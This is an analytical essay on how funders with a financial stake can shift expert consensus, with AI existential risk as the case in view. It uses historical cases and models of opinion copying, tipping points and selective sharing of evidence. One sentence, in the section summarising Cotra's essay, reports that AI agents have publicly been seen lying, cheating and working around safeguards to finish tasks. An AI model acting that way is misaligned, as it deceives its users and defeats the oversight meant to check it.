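# How Financially Interested Minorities Shape Expert Consensus about AI Risk

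## What it means for interested money to shape expert opinion

Expert consensus is broad agreement among the people who study a question. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a large machine-learning conference take charge of forming such agreement about AI, and adds that the agreement must rest on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. Governments, courts and journalists rely on expert consensus when they cannot judge the evidence themselves, so anyone whose income depends on the answer has a reason to try to influence that consensus. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe such attempts by makers of cigarettes, asbestos, fuel and soft drinks. They expect much the same from companies that make social media, search engines and AI.

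Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of human control. AI safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, especially through loss of control or misuse. Researchers disagree widely about the size of the existential risk, though Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey in which half of the respondents put its probability at 5 percent or more. AI companies could face costly regulation if experts came to think the risk large, and some of the people who study it would lose their grants if experts came to think it negligible.

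A financially interested minority is a small part of a field, or a group outside it, whose income, wealth or funding depends on which belief prevails. The influence of such a group is puzzling because most researchers in most fields have no financial stake in the answer, and one would expect them to check the group's work and catch its errors.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a disaster in heart medicine that shows how that expectation can fail. Around 1980, cardiologists believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, and many inferred that drugs which suppressed the irregular beats would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might make things worse, and the Harvard group tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular beats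 instead, which took days or weeks and tended to make the drugs look better. Drug companies funded the studies that counted beats. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and rose to prominence, and before long researchers with no industry funding were counting beats too. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply raised a patient's odds of dying. Estimates of the deaths they caused start in the tens of thousands.

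Morganroth had held the same views before the companies approached him, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. In Holman and Bruner's words, "industry did not need to corrupt a single individual". This is one case, and we can't know what cardiologists would have believed without the drug money. But it does explain how a financially interested minority could shape the consensus without outnumbering the disinterested majority, because that majority learned its methods from the people the companies had made productive.

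### What money can move

In the heart-drug case, money changed what experts believed. Money can also change what the public and policy makers think experts believe, without changing the experts' own beliefs. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a model in which scientists settle on the truth while policy makers, shown a skewed selection of those scientists' results, become nearly certain of a falsehood. Money can also change which questions get studied, so that experts hold accurate beliefs about whatever someone paid to examine but know little about the rest.

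It matters which of these has happened, partly because they look different from outside. A poll of climate scientists would have found nothing wrong during the years when climate policy stalled. A poll of cardiologists in 1985 would have given a confident wrong answer. If the problem is a study that nobody ran, a poll can't reveal it.

The historical cases differ along these lines. Tobacco companies mainly tried to influence doctors, journalists and legislators, and to make the science look unsettled. Makers of leaded petrol targeted the public health profession itself. A history from the Milbank Memorial Fund describes how they got a respected figure in the field to write an editorial belittling their critics. On climate change, the public remained divided even though scientists agreed. With social media, the problem is more that outsiders are limited in what they can study.

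### How the influence travels

The channels below overlap, and a single company may use several at once.

- *Bought opinions* are views that an expert states because someone pays for them. A common example is the Sugar Research Foundation, which in the 1960s paid Harvard doctors for a review that played down sugar's part in heart disease and stressed fat, as O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *How powerful interests use science to sway public opinion*, relate. It is a less clean example than it looks: in the full essay for Zocalo Public Square they point out that the doctors already held those views.
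- *Self-deception* needs no bargain. Every study involves judgement calls about whom to include, what to measure and when to stop, and a researcher who would gain from one answer can lean towards it at each call and sincerely believe the result. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.
- *Industrial selection* means funding researchers whose existing methods or views already suit the funder, so that they gain influence without changing their minds. The heart-drug companies did this.
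- *Selective sharing* means passing on only those genuine findings of independent researchers that favour one side.
- *Biased production* means running one's own studies and publishing only the favourable ones. Each published study can be honest and competent.
- *Distraction research* is sound research that a company funds because it draws attention to other causes of a harm. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive work on obesity and lack of exercise.
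- *Control of data or access* lets a company decide who may study its product, with what information, and whether its own researchers may publish what they find.

Of the ways money can shape expert opinion, only buying opinions requires anyone to say something they don't believe. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that most of these techniques involve no fraud, which lets companies avoid censure and regulation. Weatherall and colleagues argue that fabricating results is a poor strategy even for a company with no scruples about it. Research on a hard question will by chance produce some results that point to the wrong answer, and a company can collect and publicise these with little risk, whereas one that invents data may get caught.

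### Why a stake does not refute a claim

Taking money from an interested company doesn't by itself make an expert wrong. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming so the genetic fallacy, which McGraw Hill's glossary of reasoning defines as rejecting a claim because of its origin or history. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* discusses the underlying distinction, made famous by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, between how somebody came to a belief and what justifies it. For example, the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's research on asbestos because it wanted another cause to blame for lung cancer, and asbestos does cause lung cancer. David Freeborn, a philosopher who studies distraction research, told Northeastern University's news service that the tobacco money had the good effect of improving knowledge of asbestos, but he also called the funding "a genuine case of outright deceit".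 Both can be true because the industry's deceitful purpose doesn't change the evidence for the finding.

Motives also settle little, because someone who argued from motives alone could reject any conclusion. AI companies have an obvious reason to play down existential risk, and researchers whose salaries depend on the risk have an equally obvious reason to play it up.

The stake still matters to a reader who can't check the evidence. Textbooks usually class an appeal to a speaker's self-interest as a fallacy because it has no bearing on the merits of what the speaker said. Hitchcock disputes that classification in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. Someone working through a proof can ignore who wrote it, but someone who takes an expert's word needs to know how often the expert is wrong.

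Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a reader begins with a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.5 that a product is safe. An independent expert calls safe products safe 90 percent of the time and mistakenly calls harmful ones safe 20 percent of the time. If this expert says "safe", Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence on new evidence, gives

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{expert says safe}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

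An expert with a stake in the product might call safe products safe 98 percent of the time and harmful ones safe 60 percent of the time. When this expert says "safe", the reader's credence in safety rises only to about 0.62, so the testimony is still evidence of safety, but weaker evidence. Testimony against one's own interest can deserve extra weight, because the reader's credence in harm rises to about 0.95 when this expert says "harmful", compared with 0.89 when the independent expert says so.

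In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they would trust various research findings, then revealed a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could bias the researcher's judgement whether or not it had done so. Trust fell by 30 percent on average. It fell by 37 percent when the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44 percent when the fee was $1 million, a small difference for a hundredfold increase in pay. Barrios and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias comes more from motivated reasoning than from corrupt researchers selling results. That seems a stretch, since a survey of readers' suspicions can't show how bias arises. Their review of medical research offers more direct evidence. Industry-sponsored randomised trials had 1.3 times the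 odds of reporting a significant result that favoured the sponsor, compared with trials that had no sponsor. For observational studies, which usually leave the researcher more choices, the odds were 22.4 times as high.

Industry scientists resent this kind of discounting. Holman and Bruner quote three who call suspicion of affiliation "completely irrational" and point out that researchers in companies, universities and government come from the same schools and often the same laboratories. They may well be right about the integrity of individual researchers. But industrial selection doesn't require dishonest or poorly trained researchers. The heart-drug companies picked honest people with good training, and the field still went wrong.

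A financial stake is also only one clue among several about which expert to trust. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between rival experts. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* adapts the problem for policy makers and suggests they ask whether the arguments make sense, which experts seem more credible, which side has more experts, what interests or biases they have, and what their track records are. Interested money can also distort the other clues. If a company has spent a decade funding one school of thought, a head count of experts partly measures the funding. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, considers the harder case in which all the available experts may be biased, or the novice can't tell which ones are, and suspects that this is our usual situation.

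### Why AI risk is exposed

On existential risk from AI, most readers are in Guerrero's situation, and so are many researchers.

The evidence on whether AI could cause human extinction is indirect. Epidemiologists could count lung cancers among smokers and non-smokers, but AI researchers have no past cases to count, so they have to infer how more capable systems would behave from how present ones do. That inference takes judgement, which self-deception can bias. Even the wording of a question can be disputed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the survey that Scientific American describes, objecting that many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted.

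Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology firms generate and control the information regulators would need to judge them, and that nondisclosure agreements generally bind the firms' scientists. They compare this to a world in which only oil companies held the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Readers seem to see such control as a problem. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, readers' trust fell by 52 percent when a company that supplied private data kept the right to review the results, a bigger drop than the $1 million fee caused.

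The field also has no settled list of experts. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work but don't usually study where the technology is heading or how it will affect societies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued on the blog Cold Takes that there was no established field of expertise on AI's future, that there was no time to wait for a robust consensus, and that always insisting on one is a dangerous habit of mind. Karnofsky accepted "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in order to act in time. That risk could be high in a small community that gets its money from a few funders.

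In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, subtitled "Will we agree about AI risks in time?", Ajeya Cotra compares science to a court. Courts exclude hearsay even when it would help a jury guess correctly, and science sets aside plausible arguments until someone has established them by methods that people with different starting assumptions can accept. These rules exist partly because everyone has biases and conflicts of interest, and it is easier to verify that someone followed a rule than that they are virtuous. But the rules also slow consensus. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years.

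Cotra wants to keep the rules, because Cotra expects that policy makers who felt free to act on weaker evidence would sooner ban vaccines than write thoughtful AI regulation. But Cotra also thinks there is a serious chance that applying the rules to AI will get people killed, because the technology changes faster than anyone can study it. A randomised trial by the research group METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When METR turned to tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on for fear of having to do their normal tasks without AI.

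Even so, Cotra thinks agreement solid enough to support serious technical standards could come in time. The evidence will almost certainly stay weaker than it was for tobacco or climate change, but there is a lot of it. People once argued over whether anyone would let AI agents run unsupervised on the internet, and some people now do. Thousands of public examples show agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task. Cotra says that scientists reach agreement partly through experiments and partly by arguing about how to frame a problem and noticing whose predictions come true, and that fast progress in AI could speed all of this up.

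The hope is reasonable, but the more an agreement depends on framing and argument, the more it matters who can afford to spend years on them. Delay also costs less in a field where a trial can go out of date within a year. Tobacco companies needed decades of doubt, whereas an interested party in such a field might need only a few years. Cotra has ties of the kind at issue, having moved to METR from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to the notes to Robert Wiblin's interview with Cotra. Those ties are no reason to think the essay wrong. A reader can check its claims about Arrhenius and the METR trials without trusting Cotra, and has to rely on Cotra's judgement only for the forecast that agreement will arrive in time.

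## Models in which people copy one another

People who can't check a claim have to rely on someone else's opinion, and researchers do this too when a question falls outside their own work. The simplest mathematical models of opinion assume that people only copy one another. These models leave out evidence, so they describe a scientist running experiments poorly. But they make it possible to calculate exactly how far a few people who never change their minds can shift everyone else's opinions.

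### The voter model

The *voter model* dates from the 1970s. Each agent (a simulated person) holds one of two opinions, plus or minus, and the model repeats two steps:

1. Pick an agent at random.
2. Pick another agent at random, and give the first agent the second one's opinion.

In the basic voter model, agents copy one another at random until they all agree, and an opinion that starts with 30 percent of the agents has a 30 percent chance of winning. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies the effect of adding zealots, who influence others but never change their own opinion.

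Suppose there are $N$ agents: $Z_+$ zealots for plus, $Z_-$ zealots for minus, and $S$ free agents, of whom a share $x$ currently hold plus. When a free agent takes a turn, the chance of a switch from minus to plus is the chance that the agent holds minus, times the chance of picking someone who holds plus:

$$(1-x)\,\frac{Sx + Z_+}{N-1}.$$

The chance of a switch the other way is

$$x\,\frac{S(1-x) + Z_-}{N-1}.$$

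Both expressions contain the term $Sx(1-x)$, which comes from free agents copying each other. It cancels when we subtract one from the other, and the average drift towards plus is

$$\frac{Z_+(1-x) - Z_-\,x}{N-1}.$$

The drift stops when $x = Z_+/(Z_+ + Z_-)$. Free agents nearly always copy other free agents, but the average opinion they settle at depends only on the ratio of zealots on the two sides. If all the zealots are on the positive side, $x = 1$ and every free agent eventually adopts their opinion.

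In an example field of 1,000 researchers, 20 zealots hold plus and everyone else starts at minus. Each researcher has one turn per round on average. The share of researchers at minus shrinks by about 2 percent per round, so after $t$ rounds the zealots have converted $1 - e^{-0.02t}$ of the others. That is 63 percent after 50 rounds and 99 percent after 230.

If the field has 30 zealots for plus and 10 for minus, the plus share among the other 960 settles at 75 percent, whichever side is right. If a funder added 20 zealots for minus, the plus share would settle at 50 percent.

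The formula doesn't include the size of the field, so the same 40 zealots would also produce a 75 percent share among 100,000 researchers, though it would take about a hundred times as many rounds.

These are averages, and the actual share keeps fluctuating. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) gives the exact long-run distribution, which for a large group is a beta distribution with parameters $Z_+$ and $Z_-$. With 30 zealots against 10, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. With three against one, the average is still 75 percent, but the standard deviation is 19 points, and with one against one, every split is equally likely. As Mobilia and colleagues stress, the size of the swings depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on their share of the population. A few dozen zealots on each side could therefore hold a very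 large field near a fixed split indefinitely. This may be the more useful result for a company that only needs a question to stay unresolved, since it doesn't have to permanently persuade anyone.

Zealots in this model are no more persuasive than anyone else, so money has to affect the outcome in some other way. It can make them more visible. If funding makes a zealot three times as likely to be copied, that zealot counts as three in the formula, and ten funded zealots against ten unfunded ones would get a 75 percent share. Money can also keep the number of zealots constant, even though real people change their minds, if a company funds only those who still agree with it, as the heart-drug companies did.

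### Why some models have a threshold

In the voter model, any number of zealots on one side eventually converts everyone else. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) reaches a very different result by letting agents hold both opinions at once.

In their model, everyone starts with opinion B except a committed minority who always hold A. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, they add it and now hold both. If the listener already holds it, both of them keep only that opinion. A speaker who holds both opinions is equally likely to voice either.

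The critical size for the minority is just under 10 percent of the population. Below it, the time until everyone adopts A grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in a large population B survives more or less forever. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size. The change is abrupt, since about 65 percent of the population still hold only B when the minority is just below the critical size.

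The threshold exists because it takes two hearings to convert someone. Suppose 5 percent of agents are committed to A. A B-holder who hears A once now holds both opinions, but the next speaker will say B about 19 times in 20, which erases A. A new convert in the voter model is just as likely to meet someone from the majority and switch back. Until then, though, the convert recruits others at exactly the rate at which the majority wins converts back, so these two effects cancel and the zealots' own influence remains. In the model of Xie and colleagues, agents who hold both opinions voice A only half of the time, and their listeners need to hear it twice. The majority wins these agents back faster than they can recruit others, unless the committed group is large enough to make up the difference.

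Xie and colleagues think their model suits opinions that are easy to change, or that people change without deliberating. Such opinions are more like passing impressions than positions on which people have built careers.

### The experiment on naming faces

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea of a threshold on real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 participants online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group played in random pairs. Both partners saw the same face and typed a name for it. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was.

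Every group quickly settled on one name. Then confederates of the experimenters, whom the players couldn't tell apart from anyone else, began typing the same alternative name in every round. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 percent of the group, and on average 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

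The experiment had only ten groups. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the experiment puts the threshold for this game somewhere between the two. The result counts against a threshold of 10 percent, at least where money rewards sticking with the crowd. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 percent to be universal. They suggest their results could apply to governments that pay people to pose as ordinary users online, which is similar to a company paying people to speak in a debate.

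Their explanation is that people use whichever name they have seen most often in roughly their last dozen encounters. This rule correctly predicts about 80 percent of the players' choices. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) calculates that the rule gives a threshold of 24.2 percent in large groups. The threshold rises to about 40 percent if people remember their last 100 encounters, and falls below 10 percent if people like the new option twice as much as the old one.

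### What sets the threshold

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, explain these differences by a single factor, which is how often a person goes on to voice A when a share $r$ of what they hear favours A.

In the voter model the answer is simply $r$. Someone who hears A 10 percent of the time voices it 10 percent of the time, so nothing holds a small minority back and there is no threshold. If people instead follow the majority of the last three opinions they heard, they voice A with probability $3r^2 - 2r^3$. Someone who hears A 10 percent of the time now voices it only 2.8 percent of the time. Most of the minority's message gets lost at each retelling, and the committed group has to be big enough to compensate. If $c$ is the committed share of the population, opinion settles where what people hear matches what people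 say:

$$r = c + (1-c)(3r^2 - 2r^3).$$

One solution is $r = 1$, where everyone holds A. Other solutions exist only if $c$ is at most 1/9, so a committed minority of more than about 11 percent brings everyone to A. The threshold is 31 percent when people remember 25 opinions, and it approaches 50 percent as memory lengthens.

The threshold can depend heavily on the model's details. With a memory of two, there is no threshold, but if undecided people switch fully to whatever they hear next, Wyse and Foxall find one between 7 and 8 percent. Nobody knows nearly enough about how scientists respond to disagreement to choose between those rules.

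There is also evidence that small groups have more influence than their numbers would suggest. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which a group's influence grows as some power of its size. It cites experiments by the psychologist Latané that put the exponent at about 0.24 in one case and 0.46 in another. With any exponent below 1, zealots on only one side can't produce complete consensus, because the last few dissenters are too persuasive. If the exponent in the paper's equation is set at 0.5, 20 zealots among 1,000 researchers would leave about 480 people permanently on the other side. But research on how languages compete suggested an exponent of 1.31, which would bring a threshold back. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) finds that very small minorities can succeed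 if people have only a limited tendency to change their views, and that the size of the groups in which people talk also matters.

Reviews of the field still tend to put the tipping point near a quarter of the group. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20 to 30 percent as the typical range. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, found an average of 24 percent in models and about 27 percent in experiments and observed groups, with a range from 10 to 43 percent.

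I'd be wary of reading that average as the number of zealots a funder needs.

The average covers only the cases that tipped, and some groups never did. It also counts everyone who had adopted the new norm when its spread accelerated most, so it includes converts as well as the committed core that started it. Everall and colleagues add that the very low thresholds in some models don't appear in empirical studies, and they suspect that those models rest on unrealistic assumptions.

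### How well copying describes scientists

*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) defines an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to a statement that is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. The naming experiment fits that definition because the face had no correct name and players earned money only by matching each other.

Unlike people settling on a name for a face, scientists studying whether a drug kills people can gain a great deal by being right when their colleagues are wrong, and they get evidence from outside the group. The voter model leaves out such evidence, including the kind provided by the 1989 trial that exposed the danger of the heart drugs. The 25 percent threshold for renaming a face is therefore a poor guide to how many paid experts it would take to overturn a well-supported finding.

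Evidence can enter these models indirectly, if some of the zealots refuse to change their minds because they have checked the evidence. Braha and de Aguiar label one side's zealots correct and show that copying can then make a group more accurate than its members. With three correct zealots against one incorrect, a free agent is right 75 percent of the time, but the majority of a large group is right 87.5 percent of the time. If the incorrect zealots are more numerous, the majority is wrong more often than a free agent is. The group's accuracy therefore depends on who the zealots are, and a funder can change that without altering any evidence.

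On this reading, copying fairly describes how people judge questions outside their specialty. A machine-learning researcher who builds translation systems may never have studied existential risk, and may answer a survey question about it with roughly what colleagues seem to think. If companies and philanthropic funders support committed people on opposite sides, the model with zealots on both sides fits better than the model with zealots on one side. In the two-sided model, opinion stays split rather than one side taking over.

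Research methods also spread partly by copying. Results are easier to compare when everyone measures the same thing, so a cardiologist in the 1980s had some reason to count irregular heartbeats simply because others did. But a measure, unlike a name for a face, can be wrong, and cardiologists who counted beats were also looking at real data that seemed to support the drugs. A model that explains their mistake has to include agents who learn from evidence.

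## Models in which biased evidence misleads careful reasoners

In the models below, agents draw sensible conclusions from whatever results reach them. A financially interested party can still lead them to a false belief by influencing which results they see.

### The bandit model

The economists Bala and Goyal introduced the basic bandit model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to scientists. The model is named after the one-armed bandit, an old term for a slot machine. In it, a gambler faces two machines and can find out which pays better only by playing them.

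In the version that Weatherall and colleagues use, everyone knows that treatment A works half of the time. Treatment B is new. It works either slightly more often or slightly less often, say 55 or 45 percent of the time, and nobody knows which. Suppose that B is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better, and every round has three steps:

1. Scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B on a fixed number of patients. The others use A, which teaches them nothing about B.
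2. Scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues.
3. Everyone revises their credence by Bayes' rule.

The revision is easiest to follow in terms of odds, meaning the credence divided by one minus the credence. A success with B is 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, times as likely if B is the better treatment, and a failure is 9/11 times as likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures,

$$\ln(\text{new odds}) = \ln(\text{old odds}) + (s-f)\ln\tfrac{11}{9} \approx \ln(\text{old odds}) + 0.2\,(s-f).$$

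Only the surplus of successes over failures changes a reasoner's credence. Six successes in ten trials, a surplus of two, would raise it from 0.5 to 0.6.

A community of such scientists can go wrong without outside interference. If a run of bad luck pushes everybody's credence below 0.5, nobody tries B again, and the mistake is permanent. Zollman found that scientists with fewer connections avoid this more often, because a run of bad results reaches fewer people and somebody keeps testing B.

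### A company that never changes its mind

Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, include in their model a drug company that promotes its product whatever the results. Their historical example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had found no benefit, and the largest had found more miscarriages among women who took the drug. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s. American regulators didn't advise against DES in pregnancy until 1971, and it fell out of use largely because patients drew attention to cancers, genital deformities and infertility.

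Neither the published trials nor expert opinion can explain why doctors kept prescribing DES for threatened miscarriage. The companies' own memos show they knew that leading doctors had rejected this use, and doctors' experience with their own patients should also have discouraged them. Holman and Bruner conclude that doctors kept prescribing it mainly because of what the companies told them. Manufacturers supplied the entries in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a free handbook that more than half of busy doctors consulted every day in 1960. From 1947 until 1969 it listed DES as a treatment for threatened miscarriage and mentioned no contrary evidence. Sales representatives repeated the message in person. Holman and Bruner reach their conclusion by ruling out other explanations, so their argument depends on having considered all the alternatives. Doctors with a frightened patient and nothing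 better to offer might have kept prescribing the drug even with less encouragement from the companies.

In the model, six doctors choose between drug A, which works 51 percent of the time, and the company's drug B, which works 50 percent of the time. They estimate each drug's success rate from all the results they have seen. The company tests only B, using methods that inflate the reported success rate by 3 percentage points, to about 53 percent. Doctors give the company's data the same weight as a colleague's. The company is therefore a zealot in the voter model's sense, but it supplies data as well as an opinion.

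Suppose every doctor starts out correctly preferring A. The company is then the only one testing B, and its results eventually persuade a doctor to switch. That doctor now collects unbiased data on B, as does anyone who follows, and their combined results show that B is worse. They go back to A, which leaves the company as the only source of data on B. The cycle then repeats, so the doctors never settle permanently on A.

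Rough arithmetic shows how much work this takes. If two doctors and the company each run equally large trials of B, the pooled success rate is $(0.50+0.50+0.53)/3 = 0.51$, which only matches A. So on average about two doctors have to be using the worse drug to cancel out the company's results. If all six doctors hear from one another, that leaves four of them, or 67 percent, on the better drug. Holman and Bruner's simulations give 63 percent. When the doctors instead form a wheel, in which one doctor hears everyone and the rest hear only that doctor and two neighbours, the figure is 42 percent, because doctors in different parts of the network have to repeat the same debunking.

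This reverses Zollman's result, since more communication now helps. Doctors also do much better if they can learn whom to trust.

### Funding people who already agree

The company in that model distorts its own data, but in Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection, nobody distorts anything, and the money doesn't affect any researcher's beliefs or methods.

They built the model to fit the heart-drug disaster, in which they identify three conditions: researchers disagreed about methods, the field rewarded productive people, and companies could choose whom to fund. These conditions worked together at a conference the companies convened on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. The companies arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths was too expensive, another argued that research shouldn't use Lown's system for grading patients by risk, and Morganroth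 explained how to analyse heartbeat data. Researchers with other views attended, but the companies didn't feature them. Morganroth later wrote textbooks and sat on official advisory panels.

In the model, 20 researchers compare a drug, which succeeds 45 percent of the time, with no treatment, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. Each researcher has a method that shifts the apparent success rates up or down by a random amount, much as counting heartbeats made the heart drugs look better than counting deaths did. Each runs between 50 and 100 trials per round. The company funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, and the money pays for extra trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and their replacement learns a method from someone already in the field. The chance that a researcher is chosen as the teacher is proportional to the number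 of trials they run.

Suppose five of the 20 researchers use methods the company likes and everyone runs 75 trials. Without funding, those five train a quarter of the newcomers. If the company pays each of them for another 100 trials, they run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials and train 44 percent of the newcomers. Once ten researchers use such methods, they train 70 percent. Their results also make up a growing share of the evidence everyone else reads.

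In the simulations, even modest company funding made the field noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding lowered the odds further. Companies had no such influence if all researchers used the same method, because there were no differences in method to select among. But wide variation in methods often led the field to the wrong answer even without a company, so company funding worsened an existing weakness. Independent grants can worsen it further if they go to the most productive researchers.

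This model assumes that the company knows exactly how far each researcher's method leans, which no real company could. A reinforcement-learning model from 2023 drops that assumption. The company starts out ignorant, funds some of 100 scientists, sees who produces favourable results and adjusts its funding, while making half of its choices at random. It can still move the field to the wrong conclusion if methods vary enough. It needs the random choices because a company that commits to whoever looks promising in the first few rounds often backs the wrong scientists.

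Neither model includes anything like the trial that ended the heart-drug disaster. The simulated researchers never compare their methods or ask whether fewer irregular heartbeats mean fewer deaths. The models explain how a bad method could spread, but these omissions probably make them overestimate how long it would last in a field where someone can eventually run the decisive test.

### Choosing which results policy makers see

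Weatherall and colleagues keep the scientists unchanged and add a group of policy makers, who read studies but don't run any. The policy makers start out sceptical of B, with an average credence of 0.25, and each hears directly from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads all the scientists' studies and forwards to the policy makers only those that favour A. This strategy, selective sharing, uses only genuine studies.

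In one of their settings, 20 scientists each test B on 10 patients per round, and B's true success rate is 0.55. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so it adds about 0.2 to the log of a reader's odds. But the studies are small, so about 26 percent of them have more failures than successes by chance. These misleading studies average about three more failures than successes. If all 20 scientists test B, they produce about five misleading studies per round, with a combined surplus of about 15.8 failures.

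If a policy maker hears $k$ scientists directly and the propagandist forwards every misleading study, the average change per round is

$$\Delta \ln(\text{odds}) \approx 0.2\,(k - 15.8).$$

A policy maker therefore has to hear at least 16 of the 20 scientists to drift towards the truth. Someone who hears only ten loses about 1.2 in log-odds per round. If they start with a credence of 0.25, they fall to about 0.001 after five average rounds. Without the propagandist, they would have risen above 0.999.

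The figure of 16 depends on the questionable assumption that policy makers count a misleading study twice if they hear it from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this by arguing that repetition makes evidence more influential. That may be true of people, but a careful reasoner would notice that both reports were of the same study. If policy makers count each study once, hearing nine of the 20 is enough by the same arithmetic. When Weatherall and colleagues reran their simulations without double-counting, the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who heard many scientists, but the overall pattern was the same.

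The size of the studies matters far more. This table keeps the double-counting and changes only the number of patients in each study:

| Patients per study | Misleading studies | Scientists a policy maker must hear, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% | 16 |
| 100 | about 13% | 2 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 1 |

With 1,000 patients per study, the whole field produces a misleading result only about once in 75 rounds, so the propagandist has almost nothing misleading to send. Misleading results also become rarer when the difference between the treatments is larger.

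Adding scientists can make things worse. A policy maker who can hear from only ten scientists drifts towards the truth in a field of 12 but away from it in a field of 13. The extra scientist gives the propagandist more misleading studies to share, while the policy maker still hears from only ten scientists. Slow debate can also hurt. Zollman's sparsely connected scientists are more likely to get the right answer, but they take longer to agree, and if the propagandist is winning, each additional round moves policy makers further from the truth.

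### Many small studies and the balanced journalist

A company with its own research budget can run studies and publish only the favourable ones, a strategy called biased production. Weatherall and colleagues find that the company should always make its studies as small as possible.

Suppose ten scientists each test B on 10 patients per round, and a policy maker hears all of them. Their results contain on average ten more successes than failures. The company has the budget to test 50 patients. If it puts them all in one study, that study usually favours B and the company publishes nothing, so its published results contain an average surplus of only one failure per round. If it splits them into five studies of ten, the surplus rises to about four. If it treats each patient as a separate study and publishes only the failures, the surplus is 22 or 23, more than twice what it needs to outweigh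 all ten scientists. No journal would publish a study of one patient, so a company's studies have to be much larger than this.

Having more scientists does help against biased production, because the company gets nothing from their misleading results. Weatherall and colleagues still think selective sharing is often the better strategy for the company, since it costs less and readers can't dismiss an independent study because of who paid for it. Scientists also have their own reasons to produce the studies that a company can share. Universities reward them for publishing often, and journals prefer positive findings, so a researcher with a limited budget has good reason to run several small studies rather than one large one. Ordinarily, someone can pool the small studies and see that the misleading ones are outliers, but a propagandist makes sure that policy makers see the outliers first.

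A journalist can have a similar effect without bad intentions. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving different sides roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues model a journalist who reports one study for each side in every round and is the policy makers' only source. The policy makers still learn the truth, since studies that favour the better treatment are on average slightly stronger, but they learn it slowly. With 10 patients per study and a success rate of 0.55, raising their credence from 0.25 to 0.99 would take about 54 average rounds, compared with 14 if the journalist picked two studies at random.

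### Accurate research about something else

In both of those strategies, the misleading studies are wrong by chance, and larger studies are a defence. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses distraction research, which does not depend on such errors. A company can use this kind of research when it can no longer deny that its product causes a harm.

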